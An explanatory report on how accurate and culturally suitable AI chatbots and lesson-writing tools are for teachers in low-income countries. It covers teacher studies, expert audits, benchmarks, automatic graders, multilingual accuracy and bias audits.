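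The share of teachers using the chatbot fell from 70% in the first month after training to about 25% by the 17th month. Including the 60 teachers who never sent a query after their training day would lower these figures to roughly 62% and 22%. Teachers may have stopped using the chatbot because they caught errors and no longer trusted it, or because they ran out of questions or changed phones. In a survey three to four months after training, 72% of teachers gave greater trustworthiness as a reason for using it instead of web search, so disappointment with its accuracy is unlikely to explain most of the early decline.

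To compare the quality of the chatbot's answers with that of web search results, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers from around the world through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each rated responses to ten of the Sierra Leonean teachers' queries without knowing whether a response was the chatbot's answer or the text of a web page from the top five Google results. The raters could consult books and websites but not another chatbot. They marked 10% of the AI answers and 31% of the web pages as containing inaccurate information.

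A rating of "correct" shows what the rater believed, not whether the answer agrees with a reliable source. A rater who shares the common belief about the Dead Sea will mark the chatbot's wrong answer as accurate. Björkegren and colleagues confirmed that error and two others, but don't report whether the raters caught them. The 10% may also include correct answers that raters wrongly rejected, as the engineering students rejected correct physics.

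The figure for web pages reflects relevance as well as accuracy. Some raters marked a page down because it didn't answer the question, as when a search about "effect" returned a page about "affect", though such a page can be accurate. Raters from other countries also couldn't be expected to know whether an answer matched Sierra Leone's syllabus. To protect confidentiality, the researchers replaced three queries that named local people, places or organisations, and AI models may well do worst on such questions.

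Even with these faults, the web is a fair comparison. Every source has errors, and a ministry needs to know whether teachers would get more of them from the chatbot than from web search, the closest substitute for factual questions. Hiding the source also stopped raters from marking AI answers up or down because of their opinions of AI.

The test favours the chatbot in one respect, because each rater saw only one web page, while a person who searches can compare several. However, few teachers would open five pages on a small phone with a slow connection. A larger limitation is that only a quarter of the surveyed teachers used web search for teaching at least once a month. About 69% consulted books, which the test did not rate.

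All these answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the developers have since replaced. Expert audits of newer models are a better guide to how often a content tool is wrong today. The finding about what teachers ask is less likely to go out of date, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but doesn't make teachers better at recognising the ones that remain.

### Surveys of teachers' confidence

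More than 800 teachers replied to EdTech Hub's online survey about AI. According to Burgess, 82% already used AI, though only 45% had reliable electricity, internet and devices at school. They most often used AI to research their subject and gather information, much like the teachers in Sierra Leone.

Burgess says the respondents came from 29 low- and middle-income countries. According to EdTech Hub's own account of the survey, *What teachers are telling us about AI in education* (2025), only 15 of the 29 countries were low- or middle-income, so the 82% probably includes teachers in richer countries. Four in five respondents said they would like to join a group that gives feedback, which suggests they were keener on AI than most of their colleagues. The survey shows that many teachers in difficult conditions use AI, but it can't show what share of all teachers do, and it did not test whether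 respondents notice errors.

In Uganda, Marvin, Tibakanya and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Creating Safe, AI-Supported Learning Spaces for Teachers in Crisis Contexts*, surveyed educators in districts that host refugees. Before any training, 63.7% used AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and 17% rated their own ability to spot bias and invented facts as "poor" or "very poor". The project's summary states that 17% "possessed" a poor ability, but the charts show that these were self-ratings.

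If 17% rated themselves poor, most of the rest presumably thought they were average or better, and the experiments give good reason to doubt them. Somebody who has never caught a chatbot in a mistake may wrongly conclude that they are good at checking or that the chatbot is good at answering. One photograph in the Ugandan report shows staff after they had realised during the training that the tools were less perfect than they expected. The educators who rated themselves lowest may have been the ones who already knew this.

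Teachers who know very little about a subject can end up using the chatbot as their reference for checking answers. In Madagascar, only 4% of teachers have the content knowledge they need to teach foundational skills, according to FHI 360's *New AI chatbot aims to boost teacher pedagogical support* (2026). FHI 360, an American non-profit, tested a chatbot there with 16 teachers and education staff for three weeks. One school director said that teachers often came with questions, and that they had used the chatbot "to check and get the right answers".

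That chatbot is safer than most for this purpose because it answers only from training modules that the education ministry has approved, and it names the source document so that a teacher who owns the module can look up the passage. In the pilot, 70% of respondents called the tool very useful, but the pilot did not measure whether anyone looked up a source or found a mistake.

### What training changes

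Training can make teachers feel more able to use AI. Burgess describes a three-day AI workshop that the Aga Khan Foundation, a development agency, held for 28 teachers in Tanzania. The first day covered invented facts and bias, as well as practice with tools such as ChatGPT. The foundation surveyed 27 of the teachers before and after the workshop. The share who felt very confident using AI for their professional learning rose from 15% (about four teachers) to 63% (17), and the share who strongly agreed that they understood its risks and limitations rose from 26% to 63%.

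Nobody tested whether these teachers could find an error in a lesson. Over the next eight weeks they mostly used AI to prepare lessons, sometimes in subjects they had not trained to teach. One teacher had been paying 20,000 shillings a trip to get help with such a subject from a specialist in another town, and no longer needed to go. The teacher saved money and time but lost the help of someone who might have spotted a mistake.

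In Uganda, educators rated their ability to assess AI output more highly after training, and over 77% felt well prepared to discuss the ethics of AI. During the training they also scored chatbot answers for accuracy and cultural fit, which comes much closer to testing that ability than self-ratings do. Marvin and colleagues do not report how the educators' scores compared with an expert's.

The training pilot for theTeacher.AI measured how teachers used the chatbot. EducAid, the charity that also supported the Gemini trial, divided 160 teachers into four groups of 40, as its country director describes in Mason-Sesay's *High-tech Solutions in Low-tech Contexts*. One group got the chatbot with an introduction, another also got a short training, a third got full training in writing requests along with coaching, and the last got access only in the final month. Coached teachers used the chatbot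 most and for the widest range of tasks. If their ability to spot errors did not also improve, coaching would have brought more errors into their classrooms along with more help.

EducAid's teachers also copy AI-written exercises by hand onto flattened cardboard boxes because they have no printers. Copying forces them to read every word, so they may be more likely to catch errors than when they glance at a phone. But a mistake they miss can stay in use as long as the cardboard lasts.

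Changing the chatbot may be easier than changing its users. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that learners caught more logical errors when answers were shorter, though they did not look things up more often. Fewer learners adopted wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Users can't work out which answers to check if every answer carries a warning. Since theTeacher.AI already writes short answers, shortening them further would probably help only a little.

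Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training has to show them when their own judgement is likely to fail. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the team is now developing such a course. Any workshop could check whether its training works by giving teachers a short test at the start and the end. They would judge 20 chatbot answers in the subject they teach, four of them with planted errors, using only the books and internet connection they have at school. The organisers would go through the errors afterwards so that none reached a class.

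The test has to include correct answers, because training can make teachers suspicious without making them better at checking. These invented results show the difference:

| | Before training | Amina, after training | Joseph, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Both teachers now catch three errors instead of one. Amina has learned to recognise them, but Joseph rejects three-quarters of all answers, right or wrong, which is no better than rejecting them at random. In a survey, both might report that they understand the risks of AI much better than before. Repeating the test with new answers some months later would show whether Amina's improvement lasts.

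## Tests and expert audits of correctness

Because users miss many of a tool's mistakes, developers and ministries have good reason to look for them before release. They can use a benchmark, where they ask the AI model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. They can also use an expert audit, where people who know the subject read lessons the tool has written and mark each one against the official syllabus and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a rule for passing each one.

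Developers can easily rerun a benchmark on every new model. An audit takes hours of expert time, but it examines the text that a teacher would receive. This matters because a model that correctly answers a test question about evaporation may still get evaporation wrong in a lesson plan.

### Marking one lesson

Suppose a teacher asks a content tool for a class-four science lesson on water. The syllabus asks pupils to name the three states of water and to explain evaporation and condensation with everyday examples. An expert marks the lesson and finds these faults, all invented for this example:

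| Criterion | How the expert checks it | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Compares each statement with the textbook or a reference book | "Water evaporates only when it boils." In fact puddles dry up without boiling. |
| Answer key | Solves each exercise before looking at the key | A pot holds 2 litres of water, and 1.25 litres after boiling. The key gives the loss as 850 ml, but it is 750 ml. |
| Syllabus | Looks up each topic in the class-four syllabus | A section on latent heat, which pupils meet years later |
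| Level | Compares words and sentences with what the pupils can read | "Evaporation occurs when molecules at the surface acquire sufficient kinetic energy to overcome intermolecular attraction." |

A wrong answer key may do the most immediate harm, because a teacher who trusts it will mark correct answers wrong. Nobody can spot the error just by reading the key, since 850 looks as plausible as 750 until someone does the sum.

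Even if the section on latent heat is accurate, it would still be a fault because it takes lesson time from topics that pupils will be examined on. One teacher interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) had AI write a twelve-question test, and only three or four of the questions matched the textbook. A vice-principal in the same study limited teachers' use of ChatGPT because AI had helped write an answer that contradicted the official textbook. An examiner might reject such an answer even if it is scientifically defensible.

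Experts can partly automate the check on level with a readability formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade at which a pupil could read an English text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence about kinetic energy has 15 words and 39 syllables, which gives a grade of about 21, far beyond secondary school. "Wet clothes dry in the sun because the water turns into a gas" has 13 words and 16 syllables, which gives a grade of 4. Such formulas are meant for longer passages, and their constants apply only to English.

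Asking a tool for simpler language doesn't reliably produce it. Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom AI*, combined seven readability formulas and found that models tended to write above the requested grade even when the prompt named it. They then trained six versions of GPT-4o mini, each on answers written for one level, from the first two grades to adults. This raised the share of answers at the intended level by an average of 36 percentage points over prompting alone. Adults judged the results, so the study doesn't show whether children understood them. Oh and colleagues also warn that simple words don't make a hard idea easy. A nine-year-old might not understand a short sentence about latent heat, even if the formulas rate it as suitable for that age.

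A rubric with only these four criteria would miss some bad lessons. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (Aniefuna) describes a chatbot that recommended a video game made of square blocks for teaching radius and diameter. The suggestion contains no false statement and the topic is on the syllabus, so the rubric needs a criterion for whether an activity teaches what it is meant to teach. It also needs one for omissions, because an expert who checks only what is on the page will not notice that a lesson on water never mentions condensation. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) reports that curators of lesson plans in Karnataka complained that AI-written learning outcomes were often superficial and did not cover the full topic.

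Experts also disagree. One may fail the lesson for including latent heat, while another considers it a useful extra for quick pupils. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), two experienced tutors practised on the same AI-written lessons until they applied a rubric of 17 codes in much the same way, then rated the rest separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Without a measure of agreement, a ministry can't tell whether a tool's score reflects its lessons or the person who marked them.

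The number of lessons experts check also matters. If they read 100 randomly chosen lessons and find no wrong answer keys, the true share of lessons with wrong keys could still be as high as about 3%.

### An audit against Nepal's school curriculum

Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026) combined the two designs in *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*. They gave four models science and maths questions for grades 5 to 10 from Nepal's approved textbooks. People familiar with the curriculum then marked each answer pass or fail on seven criteria. An answer had to follow the request, get its facts right, be clear enough for the grade, use examples that suit Nepal, hold a pupil's interest, contain nothing harmful and reach the correct solution.

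The study appeared in April 2026. It gives these pass rates:

| Model | Facts | Solution | Clarity | Average of all seven criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.0% | 97.5% | 90.1% | 95.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.1% | 95.1% | 77.5% | 90.8% |

Unclear explanations were the most common failure for every model. Answers skipped steps or used university vocabulary for grade 5 ideas. Kimi K2 solved 95% of problems but explained more than a fifth of them badly and did poorly on local examples.

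The averages make the tools look safer than they are. All four models passed the harmful-content criterion every time, which raises every average, and an answer that fails one criterion still earns six marks out of seven. If markers applied all seven criteria to every answer, at least 9% of GPT-4o's answers failed at least one, because 9% failed on clarity. If no answer failed more than one criterion, the share is about 17%. A teacher would probably care more about this share than about the 97.6% average.

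The lowest score for any grade and subject was 89.9%, in grade 5 maths, compared with 96.5% in grade 9. Acharya and colleagues conclude that models struggle to simplify for younger children. The maths results fit this, but in science the lowest score was in grade 7, and the scores for grades 5 and 8 were about the same.

The Nepalese study's factual results are encouraging compared with those from Sierra Leone, where raters marked 10% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as inaccurate. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since the Nepalese study took its questions from textbooks, while teachers in Sierra Leone asked about whatever they needed.

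Acharya and colleagues don't report how many questions they used or how often their markers agreed, so readers can't tell whether the 0.2-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 is meaningful. They tested in English and recommend repeating the study in Nepali. All four models already had successors when the study came out, so its results don't show how today's models would perform. Acharya and colleagues concluded that AI tutors should be used only alongside teachers for now, which may still be right for schools using the older models.

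### Benchmarks of teaching knowledge and visual reasoning

General benchmarks test a model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or law, but not its knowledge of how to teach. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Pedagogy Benchmark to test this, using 920 multiple-choice questions from exams that Chile's education ministry sets for working teachers. The team extracted nearly 10,000 questions, translated them into English, and had a teaching expert choose and label the best ones. In one question, the task is to identify which child shows an ability to describe natural objects. The correct answer is a girl who rubs seeds in her hands and says "Prickly".

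In June 2025, scores for 97 models ranged from 28%, barely better than guessing among four options, to 89%. Many stronger models have come out in the more than a year since. A model with a high score can recognise good teaching in a description but may still teach badly, just as a trainee can pass a theory exam and still lose control of a class.

The Pedagogy Benchmark's questions and answers are public, so anyone can rerun the test, but developers can also train models on it, deliberately or by accident. Changing the details of questions can reveal memorised answers. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) did this with school-style maths problems in several languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Models often did worse when only the numbers changed, which suggests they had not really worked out the original answers.

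Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) kept the questions in their *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* private for this reason. They took 701 picture puzzles from Zambia's end-of-primary exams and an Indian school entrance test. The tasks include choosing the next shape in a sequence and working out how a folded and punched sheet of paper will look when opened. The best scores in January 2026 were 78% for Gemini 3 Flash and 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. Paper-folding questions were the hardest, and questions about counting or changes in size were easier than average.

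Huti and colleagues suggest 94% as the minimum for classroom use, because three adult markers all gave the same answer to 94% of the questions. That standard is probably too low, since each marker alone matched the agreed answer about 98% of the time. On the other hand, the questions come from aptitude tests for selecting pupils, so they are harder than the pictures in an ordinary primary lesson.

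The best score among models in the higher price range rose from the low 30s in late 2024 to around 60% in late 2025 and 78% by January 2026, so the 78% score does not show a lasting weakness of AI. Google has released newer versions of Gemini since then, so a developer choosing a model today should run the test again.

Benchmarks also contain faulty questions, and these matter more as models improve. Croteau and Heffernan (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, examined the image-based school maths questions that models still got wrong. Some images would not load, some questions lacked information needed to solve them, and some model answers were in a different format from the answer key. If a model scores 97% on a test in which 2% of the questions are broken, those questions may account for most of its errors.

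### From a model's score to a tool's error rate

An accurate score for a leading model may not reflect the accuracy of a tool used in a school, which may well run on a cheaper model. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectED*, tested several models on 3,119 questions from Vietnam's 2025 national high school exam. Gemini 3 Pro answered 92.5% correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 87.7%, and Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for a school system to run itself, 80.9%. On these questions, a tool built on Qwen3-8B would make about two and a half times as many mistakes as one built on Gemini 3 Pro.

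The researchers trained the small model further on Vietnamese textbooks and exam materials, which raised its score to 87.0%. They acknowledge that the training materials may have included some test questions, so part of the gain could come from memorization. They sorted 200 of the trained model's errors by type. About 41% were slips in long calculations, and 33% were failures to combine ideas from different parts of the textbook.

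A tool's standing instructions can also change the results. Doan and colleagues compared ordinary prompting of a model with their full system, which takes the same model through lesson planning in stages and has a teacher approve each stage. Eighteen teachers rated the full system 4.7 out of 5 and ordinary prompting 3.6. These ratings measure satisfaction, and the researchers did not count the mistakes in either set of lessons. But a benchmark of the model alone could not have detected any difference between the two, because both used the same model.

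A tool that looks up passages in a textbook can be wrong because the book is out of date. A geography book from before 2011 lists Sudan as Africa's largest country, but Algeria has been the largest since South Sudan became independent that year. A model that would answer "Algeria" on a benchmark may answer "Sudan" if its prompt includes a page from the old edition and an instruction to follow the textbook. The mistake will be the same in every lesson that uses the page.

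Teachers also send photos and voice messages. Some questions in the Visual Reasoning Benchmark have photocopying faults such as faded lines. Average accuracy across all models fell from 38% on clean images to about 30% on those with moderate faults, and the best models' accuracy fell the most. Accuracy could be even lower on a phone picture of a worn textbook. With voice messages, the software may transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty" and then write an exercise that is correct but uses the wrong number.

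Developers could catch most of these problems by sending test questions through the finished tool the way teachers do. For theTeacher.AI, that would mean asking the questions on WhatsApp and marking the replies. This is slower than testing a model directly, but it also covers the standing instructions, the textbook passages and any errors in reading a photo.

### Accuracy in different languages

The gap between leading and cheap models can be much wider in African languages than in English. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, tested what models know about the language they would help children to read. They used 137 questions about English and 135 about Kiswahili, drawn from school materials in the UK and Kenya. One question asks how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in the word "fedha" (the answer is one). The results are from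 November 2026:

| Model | English | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash, the best at $0.10 or less per million tokens | 96.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, small enough for a phone or tablet | 91.7% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-4 E2B, small enough for a phone or tablet | 73.0% | 40.7% |

Qwen3.5 9B gets almost half the questions wrong in Kiswahili, but a developer who tested it only in English might reasonably approve it for an early reading app. Specialists said a trained Kiswahili teacher in lower primary would probably score 80% to 90%, though no teachers took the test. Models that run on a phone appeal to schools without internet access, but a teacher there would often know more than the model.

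The two tests contain different questions, so the gaps are only approximate. The researchers also dropped 217 of 377 questions from the English test and 85 of 307 from the Kiswahili test because all ten models in a trial panel answered them correctly. Scores on an ordinary sample of questions would therefore be higher for both languages. The questions about Kiswahili were written in English, and a model that has to read and write Kiswahili would probably do worse.

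Small choices in marking also changed the scores. Software marked the multiple-choice answers but couldn't read the format of some replies. When an AI model re-marked those replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in Kiswahili rose from 78.2% to 81.5%.

Knowing a language is different from knowing facts about the country where people speak it. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigerian statistics in each of five languages. Leading models did best in English, somewhat worse in Nigerian Pidgin, worse again in Hausa and Igbo, and worst in Yorùbá. Two small models adapted for Nigerian languages did far worse than the leading ones, so training a model on more Hausa won't necessarily teach it facts about Nigeria.

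A model can be equally accurate in two languages on average but get different questions right in each. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English and found no overall difference in accuracy. But each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Some of this may be chance, since models can answer the same question differently even in one language. Still, if an expert has checked a tool's answer in English, a developer can't assume that the lesson is also correct in Persian.

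These tests all have right answers. For open questions, *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) used an AI model to grade the answers, and those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently lower than those in English. Because the grader might simply have preferred English, the study also had it grade some Hindi answers translated into English and some English answers translated into Hindi. The answers first written in English still scored higher, even when the grader read them in Hindi. This is good evidence that the Hindi answers really were worse, but the check covered only Hindi.

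### Building and checking an automatic grader

Experts can't read every lesson that a popular tool writes, so developers use automatic graders for some of the marking. A developer building a grader for the lesson on water would first have two experts mark the same batch of lessons separately, compare their marks, and reword the rubric wherever they disagreed. Once the experts mark consistently, they mark a larger set. The developer then writes instructions containing the rubric, the syllabus and some marked examples, and has a model grade the same lessons without seeing the experts' marks.

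The developer can keep improving the grader's instructions until its marks resemble the experts'. The final comparison has to use lessons that were not used in this process, or the grader will look better than it is.

Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when most lessons are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

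Suppose experts fail 10 lessons out of 100, and two invented graders mark the same lessons:

| Grader | Bad lessons failed, out of 10 | Good lessons failed, out of 90 | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 92% | 0.59 |

Grader A is useless because it passes every lesson, yet it agrees with the experts on 90% of them. Grader B fails 12 lessons and agrees with the experts on 92%. If it had picked those 12 at random, it would have agreed on about 80.4%, so its agreement corrected for chance is (0.92 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.59.

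The set therefore needs enough bad lessons to show whether the grader can find them. According to *SciEval* (2026), a benchmark for graders of school science materials, earlier collections consist mostly of good lesson plans because researchers assembled them to teach models to write. A developer can add bad ones by planting errors, as researchers do in experiments with users.

Graders' performance depends heavily on what they mark. In *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2025), a grader marked pupils' answers in three assessments, with a weighted kappa of 0.87 to 0.94. Weighted kappa measures agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The grader agreed with human markers as closely as they agreed with each other on one assessment, and more closely on the other two. The paper's authors did the human marking, and they may have understood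 the criteria unusually well.

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found that several models' marks for university essays agreed with human marks no better than chance (weighted kappa between −0.04 and 0.02). The criteria included originality and feasibility, on which people also disagree. Most of the models also gave inconsistent marks when the researchers repeated the request.

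Some questions in marking a lesson have one answer, such as whether the pot lost 750 ml, and a grader that works through the sum should usually find it. Judging whether an activity suits nine-year-olds is more like marking an essay. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a grader compared learning activities from different AI systems and gave nearly full marks to all of them on several criteria, while expert teachers saw more difference between them. A developer could mistake such high marks for evidence that the lessons were good.

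### Graders in low-resource languages

Developers are most tempted to use automatic graders in languages with few available experts, where they also have the fewest human ratings to check the graders against. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used graders in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight did not directly check the grader, including three that judged text in low-resource languages. Others checked it only in some of the languages they used. One paper's grader was built for conversations in five languages but compared with human ratings only in English.

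One of the reviewed papers measured the consistency of graders across 25 languages and found a kappa of only about 0.3, with the poorest results in low-resource languages. Larger models and multilingual training did not directly solve the problem. Most of the 33 papers used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so newer graders may be more consistent.

More recent results are mixed. In the Kiswahili benchmark, Lelièvre and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash mark short answers, and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on 97% of the Kiswahili answers. That agreement is high, but the graders only had to compare a word or phrase with a list of accepted answers, and an incomplete list could make all three wrong. A native speaker who reviewed the questions had to add valid answers missing from the AI-generated list.

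Judging whole passages is harder. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared AI graders with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. Their scores had a correlation of 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for whether the text was proper Bashkir at all. A perfect correlation would be 1, and 0.16 was too weak to distinguish from chance. The AI graders also gave most models middling marks, while native speakers clearly separated good models from bad ones, so an AI grader could pass a lesson written in poor Bashkir.

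AI graders can be too generous or too harsh, so a developer can't correct for this by assuming that they always err in the same direction. A study in the 2026 review found that GPT-4 tended to give higher marks than people, especially in languages with fewer resources. But *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers on 100 tutoring answers in ten African languages, found that the AI grader was usually harsher. The gap was wider in Yoruba and Zulu than in most of the other languages. With a single pass mark, a good lesson in Zulu might fail while an equally good one in Amharic passed.

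The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions also affect the results, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing both separately for each language. A school system that teaches in four languages would therefore need native speakers who know the syllabus to mark a sample in each language, and to do so again when the developer changes the grader. The sample can be fairly small. Once the developer knows how inaccurate the grader is in each language, it could use the grader to screen live answers.

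## Audits of language, culture and values

A lesson can be correct and still not suit the class. The World Bank's *The future is Africa* gives the example of a tool that writes a lesson plan about pizza for rural Tanzania, where chapati would make sense. A teacher can fix that plan by changing one word. Other mismatches are harder to notice, and people who notice them may disagree about whether they are faults.

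### Four layers of value fit

Auditors can most easily check whether a tool uses familiar examples and names. Kimi K2, one of the models that Acharya and colleagues tested in Nepal, sometimes gave pupils examples with US dollars or Western holidays.

Grammatically correct text can still use the wrong register or word for its readers. For *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), Ochieng, Ali and colleagues asked people from five African communities to read AI-written stories. A reader in Mozambique found the Portuguese fluent but full of gerunds, which are typical of Brazil. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian story in which the model called an aunt "Phuphaji", the title for the husband of a father's sister.

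Teaching style also reflects values. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write 310 lesson plans for Massachusetts civics standards. About 90% of the 2,230 activities required pupils only to remember, understand or apply information, and requesting a "highly interactive" lesson changed little. Chen, Cheng and colleagues, in *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, found that 90 plans from commercial lesson generators were mostly teacher-centred, with few choices for pupils. Some school systems would not consider this a fault, and a plan full of group discussion might suit a room with 80 pupils on fixed benches even less than a teacher-centred one.

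The last layer is contested norms, such as religion, gender, national history, discipline and sex education. Local knowledge alone can't settle these, because people who know a place equally well want different things. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), educators in Hawai'i said that AI tools presented Hawaiian history from a Western perspective, and one asked where Queen Liliʻuokalani's perspective was. She was the last ruler of the Hawaiian kingdom, which a group of mainly American and European residents overthrew in 1893. On discipline, a chatbot may advise a teacher to talk privately with a pupil who is always late, while some parents would expect the cane, which the law might forbid.

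### The Nepalese rule on local examples

Acharya and colleagues used a very blunt rule to judge whether examples were familiar. Markers passed an answer on local relevance only if its examples suited Nepal, for example by drawing on its geography, plants or culture, and the marking scheme specified "Generic/Western examples = Fail". GPT-4o passed 97.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95.0%, Qwen3-235B 90.3% and Kimi K2 80.1%. In grade 5 maths, Kimi K2 passed only 61% of the time.

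A pass-or-fail rule makes marking quick, and a ministry can write it into a contract. But some of the test questions already named something local, such as plants of the Terai, Nepal's southern plains, or a loan in Nepalese rupees. A teacher who types only "explain photosynthesis" gives the model no local detail and may get generic examples more often.

The rule also ignores differences within Nepal. Acharya and colleagues count snow in a tropical setting as irrelevant, which is reasonable for the Terai, but children in the high Himalaya see snow every winter. Their own good example, buying momos (dumplings) in Kathmandu, may mean little to a child who has never visited the capital. Read strictly, the rule would also exclude a sum about pencils, though no pupil in Nepal would find pencils strange.

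### Comparing a model's answers with a national survey

Researchers can also give a model a questionnaire that people have answered. The World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs about religion, politics, society and work, collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the survey to four models, for 13 combinations of language and country that included Kenya, Egypt and India. They scored the gap between a model's answer and people's answers from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, if the model says yes and 70% of people said yes, the gap is 0.3. GPT-5.4's average gap depended on how the researchers brought the country in:

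| Request | GPT-5.4's gap from local answers |
|---|---|
| The question in English, with no country | 0.34 |
| "I am from Kenya" (or another country) | 0.34 |
| "Answer as if you are from Kenya" | 0.31 |
| "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | 0.27 |

Telling GPT-5.4 where the user came from closed only about 2% of the gap, while asking it to predict local answers closed about a fifth. The model therefore had some knowledge of the country that it did not use when answering a person from there. Prediction helped most on religion and much less on trust in institutions and democracy. A content tool's standing instructions often describe its users, for example as teachers in Kenya, which is closer to telling the model where the user is from than to asking it to predict local answers.

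Asking questions in the local language instead of English left three of the four models slightly further from local answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) had found that the language of a question could steer models strongly towards a country's opinions, so the effect may depend on the model. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked models to predict Arabic speakers' answers, all four general models moved closer to those answers, but Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved away from them.

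Comparing a model's answers with survey responses does not test the lessons it produces. A model could correctly predict how Egyptians feel about religion and still write a story in which an Egyptian family eats bacon. The comparison also favors majority views, because each model gave only one answer per question. On a yes-or-no question, the majority's answer always scores best, and where people split 70 to 30, even that answer leaves a gap of 0.3. Wedgwood and colleagues warn that a match with the survey does not make an answer morally right.

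National averages hide differences within a country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore compares models with social groups in 29 European countries and Israel, and *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) separates countries with one main ethnic group from more ethnically mixed ones. Sierra Leone and Nepal did not take part in the 2017–2022 survey.

Refusals also leave gaps in audits. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses a single survey question, which its researchers chose over others that models seemed more likely to refuse. An audit designed this way can easily leave out the subjects that schools argue about most.

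### Counting whose lives the stories show

For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to write bedtime stories for families from 35 countries. The requests came in pairs that differed only in whether the story was for a daughter or a son. Across about 62,000 stories, those for sons used 8.5% more words about agency, such as acting and achieving, and 6.7% fewer about warmth and community.

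In the raw counts, stories for sons had 34.9 agency words per 1,000, and stories for daughters had 32.1. The difference is less than half a word in a 150-word story, so a teacher could not notice it in one story or even ten. A class that hears hundreds of stories may get a slightly different picture of boys and girls, though the researchers did not test what children take from them. The counts also cover every character, so a brave grandmother in a story for a son adds to the sons' total.

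In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) coded about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages. In one model's stories, words such as "forest" and "river" were more common for boys and "kitchen" for girls. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the English pattern had little in common with the patterns in several other languages, so an audit in English would have missed them. The smallest model showed almost no difference between boys and girls, but Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its generic, repetitive writing, which means a low bias score can reflect poor stories.

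Stories with local names can still carry foreign assumptions. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to finish stories about people with different South African names. Black African characters tended to face hardship and rely on their families' sacrifices, while white Afrikaner characters moved easily through institutions. ChatGPT's Mthokozisi Sithole whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu and keeps a notebook of goals that sometimes feel impossibly big. Schalk, who has an Afrikaner name, has a month-by-month plan that includes joining the engineering society at university. The isiZulu would probably satisfy a marker who checks only for local detail, as under the Nepalese rule.

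McKenna and Tshuma call their study exploratory. They chose the names, read the 96 stories themselves, and described the patterns without counting them. Their findings justify a larger study in which the readers don't know which name a story began with.

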